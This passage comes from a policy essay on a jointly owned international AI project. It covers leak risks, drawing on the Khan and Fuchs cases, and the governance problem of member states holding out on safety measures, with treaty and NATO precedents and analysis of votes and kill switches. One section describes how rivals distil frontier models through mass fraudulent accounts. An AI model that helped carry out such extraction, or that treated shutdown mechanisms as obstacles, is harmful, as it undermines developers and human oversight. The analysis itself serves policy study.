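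The usual defence is to divide up the work so that few people know a whole method. At the highest security level Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, nobody could work in more than one of the most secret groups. Staff would do all their work at approved sites, face limits on travel, and perhaps live on site. The experts disagreed about whether these measures were worthwhile. They would be especially hard to impose on researchers from nine countries, who would presumably want to visit home.

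### A translator at Urenco

The best-known theft from a jointly owned project involved uranium enrichment. In 1970, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to jointly enrich uranium using fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. Their joint venture, Urenco, would make fuel for power stations, but centrifuges can also produce material for bombs.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor of the venture in 1972. His employer soon let him visit the enrichment plant at Almelo, although he wasn't cleared to enter it. In late 1974 Urenco's Dutch partner needed someone to translate the German designs for two advanced centrifuges. Khan knew both languages, so he got the job and spent 16 days in one of the most secret parts of the plant. He had already written to Pakistan's prime minister offering to help with a nuclear programme.

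One of Khan's colleagues, Frits Veerman, became suspicious and told his superiors, who did little. Khan's employer moved him away from centrifuge work in October 1975, and in December he left for Pakistan with copies of centrifuge designs and the names of about 100 companies that supplied parts and materials. He went on to lead Pakistan's centrifuge programme, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

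Shared ownership clearly contributed to the leak. The German designs were in the Netherlands because the partners had pooled their work, and they had to be translated because the partners used different languages. Britain and West Germany also relied on Dutch checks of a Dutch subcontractor's staff. But shared ownership was not the only cause, since a national project can also have careless subcontractors and managers who ignore warnings.

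### Spies at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933. He joined British research on the atomic bomb in 1941 and was soon passing secrets to the Soviet Union. In late 1943 he went to the United States with a group of scientists whom Britain lent to the Manhattan Project. The Americans accepted Britain's assurance that he was reliable and didn't investigate him themselves, although the British security service had reports of his communist past. From August 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the bomb. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

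The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that the Soviet Union could have built its first bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. It tested a bomb in 1949, so spying probably shortened the American lead by two or three years.

A joint AI project could repeat the mistake with Fuchs if each government vetted its own staff, because all the members would depend on the least careful one. A common vetting office would help, but some governments might not let foreigners question their citizens. The five English-speaking founders in MacAskill's plan already share intelligence and would probably find this easier than the other four would.

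However, sending the British home would not have kept the bomb secret. Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, also told the Soviet Union about the plutonium bomb. He and Fuchs didn't know about each other's spying, and Soviet officials could check each man's account against the other's. David Greenglass, an American machinist there, passed on sketches. Historians didn't identify another American spy at Los Alamos, the engineer Oscar Seborer, until 2019.

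Los Alamos had one known spy among about two dozen British scientists, and at least three among several thousand American staff. The British rate is much higher, but it is based on one man, Klaus Fuchs, and most of the American staff knew much less about the bomb than the British scientists did. These cases are better evidence about vetting than about how the number of governments holding a secret affects leaks. Fuchs got in because the United States trusted Britain's checks, while the American spies got in even though their own government was responsible for checking them.

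### Copying a model by asking it questions

A rival can also learn from a model without getting into a data centre or recruiting a spy. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of creating more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using them for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. That averages only about 670 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked like those of busy customers. In September three American agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese companies of running similar campaigns since 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that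 the companies extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models produce.

Distillation may already have shortened the American lead. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. It cites an American developer's finding that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu was about as good at building complete cyberattacks as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, that American model had been considered too dangerous for general release. But the committee was making a case for tougher measures against China, and nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much of their progress comes from copying, a point Transformer makes about another Chinese model, Kimi K3.

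The risk of distillation depends on who can use the model and how closely the project watches them, so splitting the weights or removing some of the owners doesn't reduce it. Under MacAskill's plan, the project would sell restricted access to cooperative countries outside it, and some of their companies might pass the model's answers on. But a project with no competitors could refuse suspicious customers without worrying that a rival would take their business.

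### One target or several

Merging several developers into one project leaves fewer security systems that can fail. The merged project could also spend more on each and get help from government security agencies. But Hadshar and Davidson, writing for Forethought, expect a single project to attract more serious attacks, which might also come earlier, before its defences were ready. A very large project could also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate developers had between them.

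Suppose five companies each have a 10% chance per year of losing their model weights. The chance that at least one does is 41%. If they merge, and the stronger attacks outweigh the better defences, the single project might have a 20% chance. A terrorist group that would settle for any of the five models would then be about half as likely to get one, but a government that wants only the best model would be twice as likely to get it, because the leading company's risk was 10%.

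This fits Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion that centralising is more likely to stop dangerous AI from spreading widely than to stop China from stealing it. But if the joint project ran its model in three countries, and each data centre had the same 20% risk, the chance of a theft would be 49%, which is higher than for the five companies, whoever the thief was.

Current defences are probably too weak for such a target. RAND's security scale runs from level 1, which stops amateurs, to level 5, which might stop the most capable governments' top-priority operations, each of which could involve 1,000 people and $1 billion. Companies don't publish their levels, but the speaker in *Security*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers had roughly finished level 2 and were moving to level 3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. A few might have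 been starting on level 4.

Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that wants AI developers to be able to reach security level 5 by 2028 or 2029. They doubt that companies can vet staff well enough without government help. A joint project would have that help from the start, but secure buildings and chips take years to develop. If governments founded a project in 2027, its opponents would have a good reason to attack before it reached level 5.

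Alper wrote in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few thefts of model weights were publicly known when Representative Ro Khanna asked five American companies about attempts to steal theirs. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company may not notice a skillful theft, or may notice it and prefer not to announce it.

Sharing ownership could also reduce the number of governments that want to steal the project's models. A member can use them legally, so it has less reason to spy, although one that expected its partners to push it out might want a copy as insurance. Most of the founders in MacAskill's plan are American allies, which were probably not the most dangerous potential thieves anyway. The effect would be much larger if China joined, but then the government most likely to steal the models would be inside the project.

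MacAskill also hopes that rewarding cooperative outsiders will discourage theft, since a country that launched cyberattacks on members would lose those rewards. But members could punish a thief only after noticing the theft and proving who was responsible. The public did not learn about Khan's theft until 1979, more than three years after he went home.

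## Members who block safety measures to gain something else

Even after catching a thief, the members of a joint project would have to agree on a punishment. A member whose vote the others needed could withhold it until they gave it something in return, such as a trade deal or a data centre. It could do the same when the others wanted to pause a training run or adopt stricter tests. Critics of shared control worry that this bargaining would leave dangerous systems running.

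A government may refuse a safety measure for reasons other than bargaining. It may honestly disagree about the danger, as American and Russian engineers seem to have done over the leak on the International Space Station. It may also have a direct interest in the activity, for example because a pause would cost its own companies money. A hold-out, by contrast, doesn't much mind the measure but wants something in return for accepting it, often something unrelated.

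These motives have different remedies. More evidence might persuade a government that honestly disagrees. It probably wouldn't persuade one that is protecting an industry, but that government might agree if the others covered its losses. Paying a member to stop holding out also works, but it gives every other member a reason to hold out next time. Voting rules that give no single member a veto are better. In practice, governments seldom admit to holding out, and one government can have several motives at once.

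### Ten attempts to list asbestos

The Rotterdam Convention is a treaty between 167 parties about trade in hazardous chemicals. Exporters of any chemical on the treaty's main list have to respect each country's decision about whether to import it, but listing a chemical doesn't ban it. The parties can add a chemical only by consensus, so any one of them can keep it off the list.

The Rotterdam Convention's scientific committee recommended listing chrysotile, or white asbestos, in 2005. Chrysotile causes cancer and is the only type of asbestos still in wide commercial use. The parties agreed in 2006 that it met the criteria for listing, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), but they have never listed it. The convention's *Chrysotile asbestos* page records nine conferences between 2006 and 2023 that considered the listing without reaching consensus. A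 tenth conference also failed to agree on it in May 2025.

Only a handful of governments objected each time. In 2011 they included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam, as Insurance Journal (2011) reported. After another failure in 2017, Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances* quoted Arthur Frank of Drexel University, who called it "the tyranny of the minority". By 2025 the objectors were Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, India and Zimbabwe. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the Triple Conference of the Parties* (2025) says they claimed there was too little scientific evidence of harm, and also pointed to the economic importance of asbestos, which isn't one of the treaty's criteria. (The EU supports the listing, so it is not a neutral witness.)

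The economic argument probably matters more than the scientific one. Russia and Kazakhstan are among the largest producers of asbestos, and India is the largest importer. Canada's change of position is stronger evidence. It objected to the listing while its asbestos mines were operating, but the last ones stopped work in 2011. In 2012, after Quebec's new government said it would cancel a loan to reopen one, Canada announced that it would no longer oppose the listing, although the science had hardly changed since the year before.

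It would be hard to get the objectors' consent by offering them something in return, because they want the trade to continue as before and the consensus rule already lets them ensure that. Other governments have therefore tried to change the rule. In 2016, twelve African countries proposed amending the article on how parties change the lists, but the proposal was gone by 2019, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Proposed amendments* page. Switzerland and Australia then led a proposal for a second list. If a few countries kept a chemical off the main list, three-quarters of the parties taking part could add it to the second one. A brochure from the Rotterdam Convention (2023) says the change would apply only to parties that ratified it.

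Creating the second list also needed a three-quarters majority. In May 2023 the proposal won 92 of 132 votes, or 70%, seven votes short. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Be Aware of Toxic Chemicals in Everyday Life* (2023) describes how Russia twice appealed against holding the vote, and each appeal needed a secret ballot, which took hours.

Some objections eventually end. In 2025 the parties agreed to list the pesticide carbosulfan, after failing to agree on it at four earlier conferences. Chrysotile is on the agenda again for the next conference. Down To Earth's *Global chemical review committee adopts guidance on insecticide methyl parathion* (2026) reports that the conference will take place in Panama City from 19 to 30 April 2027.

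The pesticide disputes also show how hard it can be to separate motives. A draft meeting report from the Rotterdam Convention (2025) describes governments that opposed listing chlorpyrifos, some because they wanted more evidence of harm and others because their farmers had no affordable alternative. Brazil argued that private certification schemes often forbid farmers to use any listed pesticide, so a listing can hurt exporters even though the treaty bans nothing. The EU's side cited a study that found no conclusive evidence of an effect on prices or trade. If Brazil is right, changing how the schemes use the list might end its objection without weakening the safety measure.

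### Fighter jets and Sweden's entry into NATO

NATO can admit a new country only if every member agrees. Sweden applied in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Turkey objected, saying that Sweden sheltered Kurdish militants and restricted arms sales to Turkey. These complaints concerned Sweden's own conduct, and Sweden responded by allowing arms exports again and tightening its terrorism laws.

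In October 2021, seven months before Sweden applied to join NATO, Turkey asked to buy 40 F-16 fighter jets from the United States and equipment to modernise 79 older ones. Members of the US Congress resisted the sale. In December 2023 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan publicly linked progress on the jets to the Turkish parliament's vote on Sweden, although the purchase had nothing to do with Sweden. Parliament approved Sweden's entry on 23 January 2024, and three days later the US government formally notified Congress of the sale, worth about $23 billion.

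Hungary was the last NATO member to approve Sweden's application to join. It voted on 26 February 2024, three days after Sweden agreed to sell it four fighter jets. Sweden joined on 7 March, almost 22 months after applying.

Turkey was probably holding out for something else by the end, but that was not its only motive. It had approved Finland's entry in March 2023, which suggests that at least some of its complaints about Sweden were genuine. Both sides were bargaining. In early 2023, a group of American senators said Congress shouldn't consider selling Turkey the jets until Turkey approved both countries' entry.

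The delay did Turkey fairly little harm. Any extra danger of a Russian attack while Sweden waited fell mainly on Sweden, so the case doesn't show whether Turkey would have kept delaying if it had faced the same danger.

### Who gains from a deadlock

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a general theory of such situations in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Tsebelis argued that adding veto players never makes change easier, and that how much harder they make it depends on what they want.

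Suppose a joint project tests every model for two months before release. Three members, each with a veto, prefer three, six and nine months. Each will accept any proposal closer to its preference than the current two months. The member that prefers three months will therefore accept up to four, which is as far from three as two is. The others would accept much longer testing, but they need its consent, so testing can't rise above four months.

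If a fourth member joins and prefers five months, nothing changes, because it would accept any increase the other three would. But if the new member thinks two months is already enough, the members can't lengthen the tests. The number of governments with a veto therefore matters less than whether one of them is content with things as they are.

The default outcome matters just as much. Suppose the treaty says instead that every model gets ten months of testing unless the members agree otherwise. The member that prefers nine months will reject anything below eight. With the same preferences and vetoes, the three governments now end up with eight to ten months of testing instead of two to four.

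In *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf described how governments get stuck with bad defaults. He studied German federalism and the European Community, where important decisions needed the agreement of all or nearly all the governments involved. If governments can't agree to start a joint programme, each can still act alone, but if they can't agree to change an existing one, the old policy continues. The European Community kept paying farmers to produce more butter and grain than anybody wanted, partly because the governments whose farmers benefited could block reform. Those governments also had to consent to any change in the voting rules, so the others couldn't easily take away their veto. The supporters of a second chemicals list faced much the same problem.

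Scharpf thought unanimity can work when governments trust each other and look for the best joint solution, but tends to fail when each bargains for itself. A unanimity rule that seems harmless when an AI project is founded and its members are on good terms could cause trouble ten years later.

If work continues by default and every member must agree to a pause, each member can demand something in return for agreeing. If work instead stops by default until every member agrees to resume, each can make similar demands before a restart. Under either rule, a member that is happy with the default can demand the most because it loses least by waiting.

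Delay also carries different risks under the two defaults. Suppose each month of work carries a 1% chance of disaster. If work continues until members agree to pause it, three months of haggling add a risk of 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If eight members held out for three months each, one after another, the risk would reach 21%. If work stops until members agree to restart it, three months of haggling add none of that risk but use up half of a six-month lead. Stopping by default is therefore safer unless a careless rival is close behind.

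A time limit also determines what happens if the parties fail to agree. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends that limits on AI development last five years, after which the parties would have to agree on an extension or on conditions for relaxing them. A government that wanted the limits to end could refuse every proposal until they expired. The paper also points out that if the limits end only once a particular state has joined a joint project, that state can keep them in force by staying out.

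One solution the paper mentions is to let a subset of the parties decide. Each member's leverage falls quickly once a vote no longer has to be unanimous. Suppose a pause needs six of nine votes and seven members want it. If one of the seven demands something in return for its vote, the other six can go ahead without it. If all nine privately wanted the pause, four would have to hold out together to block it, and the others would need to win over only one of them.

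Members can also obstruct safety work by blocking appointments. At the 2025 chemicals conferences, Russia and Belarus prevented the Central and Eastern European countries from nominating anyone for 16 posts, according to the Council of the European Union. The regional group had no way to vote, so the posts stayed empty. An AI project could lose its safety officer in the same way. The treaty could prevent this by naming a deputy who takes over until members agree on a successor.

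### Would a hold-out risk a disaster?

Supporters of shared control can reasonably reply that a government delaying a pause may also suffer from the disaster the pause is meant to prevent, so its threat to keep blocking may not be believable. In the example of the shared boiler, the household that wanted a new kitchen would have breathed the same carbon monoxide as the others.

Suppose a hold-out demands a concession worth $10 billion to it, which would cost the other members the same amount. Until one side gives way, there is a 1% risk each month of a disaster that would cost each side $500 billion. A three-month deadlock would therefore cost each side about $15 billion on average. The other members would rather concede than accept that loss, and the hold-out would rather drop its demand, but each side wants the other to give way first. This is a game of chicken, named after a contest in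 which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

Let p be the hold-out's estimate of the chance that the others will pay. It gains $10 billion if they do and loses $15 billion if they don't, so holding out is worthwhile only if

10p > 15(1 − p), or p > 0.6.

A hold-out that shares the others' view of the danger therefore needs to be more than 60% sure they will pay. But one that thinks the monthly risk is only 0.1% expects three months of deadlock to cost it $1.5 billion, so it will hold out if it thinks the chance of payment is above 13%. The threshold is also 13% for a hold-out that accepts the 1% risk but expects to lose only $50 billion, perhaps because it thinks the damage would mostly happen elsewhere.

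If everybody thought the risk was 0.1%, the hold-out would have little leverage, because the others would rather accept a $1.5 billion risk than pay $10 billion. The threat works best when the other members are frightened and the hold-out is not, or seems not to be.

This gives a hold-out a reason to exaggerate its doubts. A minister who privately agrees that a system is dangerous can say she finds the tests unconvincing, then offer to be flexible if her country gets a data centre. Her colleagues can't easily tell this from honest disagreement. It would help if each government's experts recorded their estimate of the danger before the politicians started to negotiate. A minister whose experts had put the danger at 1% a month would find it harder to pretend she wasn't worried.

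Shared danger may also restrain governments less than it does in the model. The countries that block the asbestos listing put their own miners and builders at risk, but asbestos takes decades to kill, and the officials who decide are seldom exposed to it. The risk of a sudden AI disaster would probably restrain officials more, but a danger that some of them considered speculative might not.

The members could reduce haggling by agreeing on compensation in advance. A fund could pay members that lost money during a pause, at fixed rates for the computing power they had to leave idle. This would help most with members with a direct interest. A hold-out might still ask for more, but the others could point to the fixed rates and refuse.

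### Votes in MacAskill's plan

The plan MacAskill describes in his note for Forethought avoids some of these problems by giving one member most of the votes. Votes depend on equity in the project. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, including cooperative non-members. Non-founding members, which could be countries or companies, could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies would get no votes.

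The ban on company votes limits private power, but it also strengthens the United States. Shares bought by companies carry no votes, so each government's votes count for more. The effect also depends on whether the reserved shares carry votes. They appear not to, at least for non-members, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

| Who buys the 23% | Do the reserved shares carry votes? | US share of votes | Other eight founders' share |
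|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52% | 15% |
| Countries | No | 58% | 17% |
| Companies | Yes | 68% | 19% |
| Companies | No | 78% | 22% |

In every row, the United States has the majority it needs for ordinary decisions. If companies buy all the shares open to them, it also has the two-thirds needed for major decisions, such as when to deploy a model. If the reserved shares carry no votes, it reaches two-thirds once companies own 12 of the 23 percentage points. Unsold shares would presumably have the same effect, so the United States might well start out with two-thirds.

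The main protection for the other founders is therefore the additional requirement that six of the nine founders agree. With that requirement, either the United States or any four founders can block a deployment. But the requirement appears only in MacAskill's summary of his proposal. His draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for a major decision, with no separate count of founders. If governments signed that draft, the United States might be able to deploy a model over the objections of all eight other founders. The omission is probably an oversight in an informal draft and would be easy to correct.

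Small founders could sometimes have a lot of leverage even without the additional requirement. In the first row, the nine founders together have 67% of the votes, barely enough for a major decision. If the non-founding countries voted against a deployment, any one of the eight smaller founders could stop it or demand something for its vote.

A model stays unreleased until the members agree, so members who hold out over deployment usually delay benefits rather than safety measures. However, the members might want to replace a faulty model already in use with a safer one. If the replacement counted as a new deployment, four founders could keep the faulty model running while they bargained.

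Neither the summary nor the draft treaty lists pausing or resuming development as a major decision. Decisions not on the treaty's list take a simple majority, so the United States could pause development on its own. No other member could demand concessions in return for agreeing to a pause, because the United States wouldn't need its consent. But the other eight founders couldn't pass a pause without the United States, however worried they were. The plan therefore reduces the danger from small hold-outs by relying heavily on the judgment of one government, which may have a direct interest in continuing development.

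The draft treaty also says development must follow a safety policy adopted by two-thirds of the votes. It doesn't say whether work may begin before the members have adopted one. If it may, the United States has little to lose by rejecting every policy that would restrict it, since it controls ordinary decisions in the meantime. If no large training run may start without a policy, the United States has a reason to compromise, but other countries with more than a third of the votes between them could hold out for favours. (If the United States already has two-thirds of the votes, it can write the policy itself.)

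Choosing the company that develops the AI is a major decision too. Replacing a careless company would presumably need the same majority, so four founders could protect it. They might do so because they thought it was careful, or because it had promised to build data centres in their countries.

### The Baruch Plan and vetoes on punishment

The draft treaty also treats enforcement of the project's agreements as a major decision. With more than a third of the votes, the United States could therefore block any penalty for its own violations. If the treaty included the six-founder requirement, any four founders could also block a penalty against one of the four.

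Governments argued about this problem at the start of the nuclear age. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to a UN commission on atomic energy, under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, including uranium mines and plants that could make bomb material. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Baruch insisted that states that broke the rules should be punished, and that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

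The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the United States and the Soviet Union, could each veto such a punishment. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, refused to give up the veto. Keeping it would have let the Soviet Union cheat without being punished, but there was also a more legitimate reason to keep it. The Soviet Union had few allies at the UN, so without a veto, the United States and its allies could have decided whether it was guilty. Gromyko proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, and leave the Security Council's rules unchanged.

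On 30 December the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. This achieved little, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. Without an agreement, each country remained free to build its own bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

Besides the veto, the two sides disagreed about inspections and about whether the United States should disarm before or after other countries accepted controls. Stalin already had a bomb programme and might have rejected any plan that would have stopped it. The case shows that a dispute over vetoes can block an agreement, but settling this one might not have been enough to reach a deal.

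Dean Acheson, whose committee had prepared the proposals that Baruch built on, thought the argument about the veto was largely irrelevant. If a great power seized the authority's plants and began making bombs, no vote at the UN would stop it. International control was valuable mainly because such a seizure would be obvious and other governments would have time to respond.

An AI project that invited China to join later would face a similar dispute. The United States could block penalties against itself, but China could not do so alone, because even if it bought every share open to non-founders, it would have only about a quarter of the votes. China might reasonably object to a rule that the United States had avoided. Giving both countries a veto would be fairer, but neither could then be punished by vote. In that case, as Acheson's argument suggests, the members would need early warning of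 a violation and ways to respond that don't depend on a vote.

### Kill switches as threats

The kill switches in MacAskill's plan are one such response, since the founders could use them against an American takeover without winning a vote. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept them, and he doesn't specify whether one founder could use them alone.

If any one founder could order a shutdown, each would have a veto over whether the project ran at all. A government that had lost a vote on where to build a data centre could threaten to shut the project down. With 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a 30-day shutdown would waste $144 million of computing time. A typical small founder, with just under 2% of the equity, would bear less than $3 million of that. The other members might find it cheaper to give the government what it wanted, especially if a rival was catching up.

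The founder would also have to consider how the others would respond. The United States could impose tariffs, push it out of the project or secretly disconnect the switches. The last is the most worrying, because if members used the switches to win contracts, the United States would have a good excuse to remove them, and nobody would have a switch when one was needed to stop a takeover.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* mentions a related idea, in which governments hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. This gives a hold-out even more leverage than a kill switch, which somebody has to activate, because a system that needs fresh keys from every member stops as soon as one of them does nothing. Doing nothing is politically easier, since a government can blame a delay on lawyers or a missing signature.

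MacAskill also describes a weaker version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns part of the computing power and can destroy only its own chips. If the eight smaller founders owned half of the 100,000 chips between them, each would have about 6,250. At $30,000 a chip, carrying out the threat would cost a founder nearly $190 million and the project only about 6% of its computing power, so it would be a poor way to win a contract. But this arrangement would also protect less well against a takeover, because even if all eight destroyed their chips, the United States would still have half of the original total.

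A time limit on each shutdown might work better. Any founder could turn the data centres off for three days, but they would come back on unless three other founders confirmed the danger. A founder acting alone could then waste only about $14 million of computing time before it had to convince three other governments. In a real takeover, the other seven smaller founders would probably be just as alarmed and would confirm the shutdown quickly. The limit would work less well if only one government had noticed a loss of control, since three days might not be enough to persuade anyone else.
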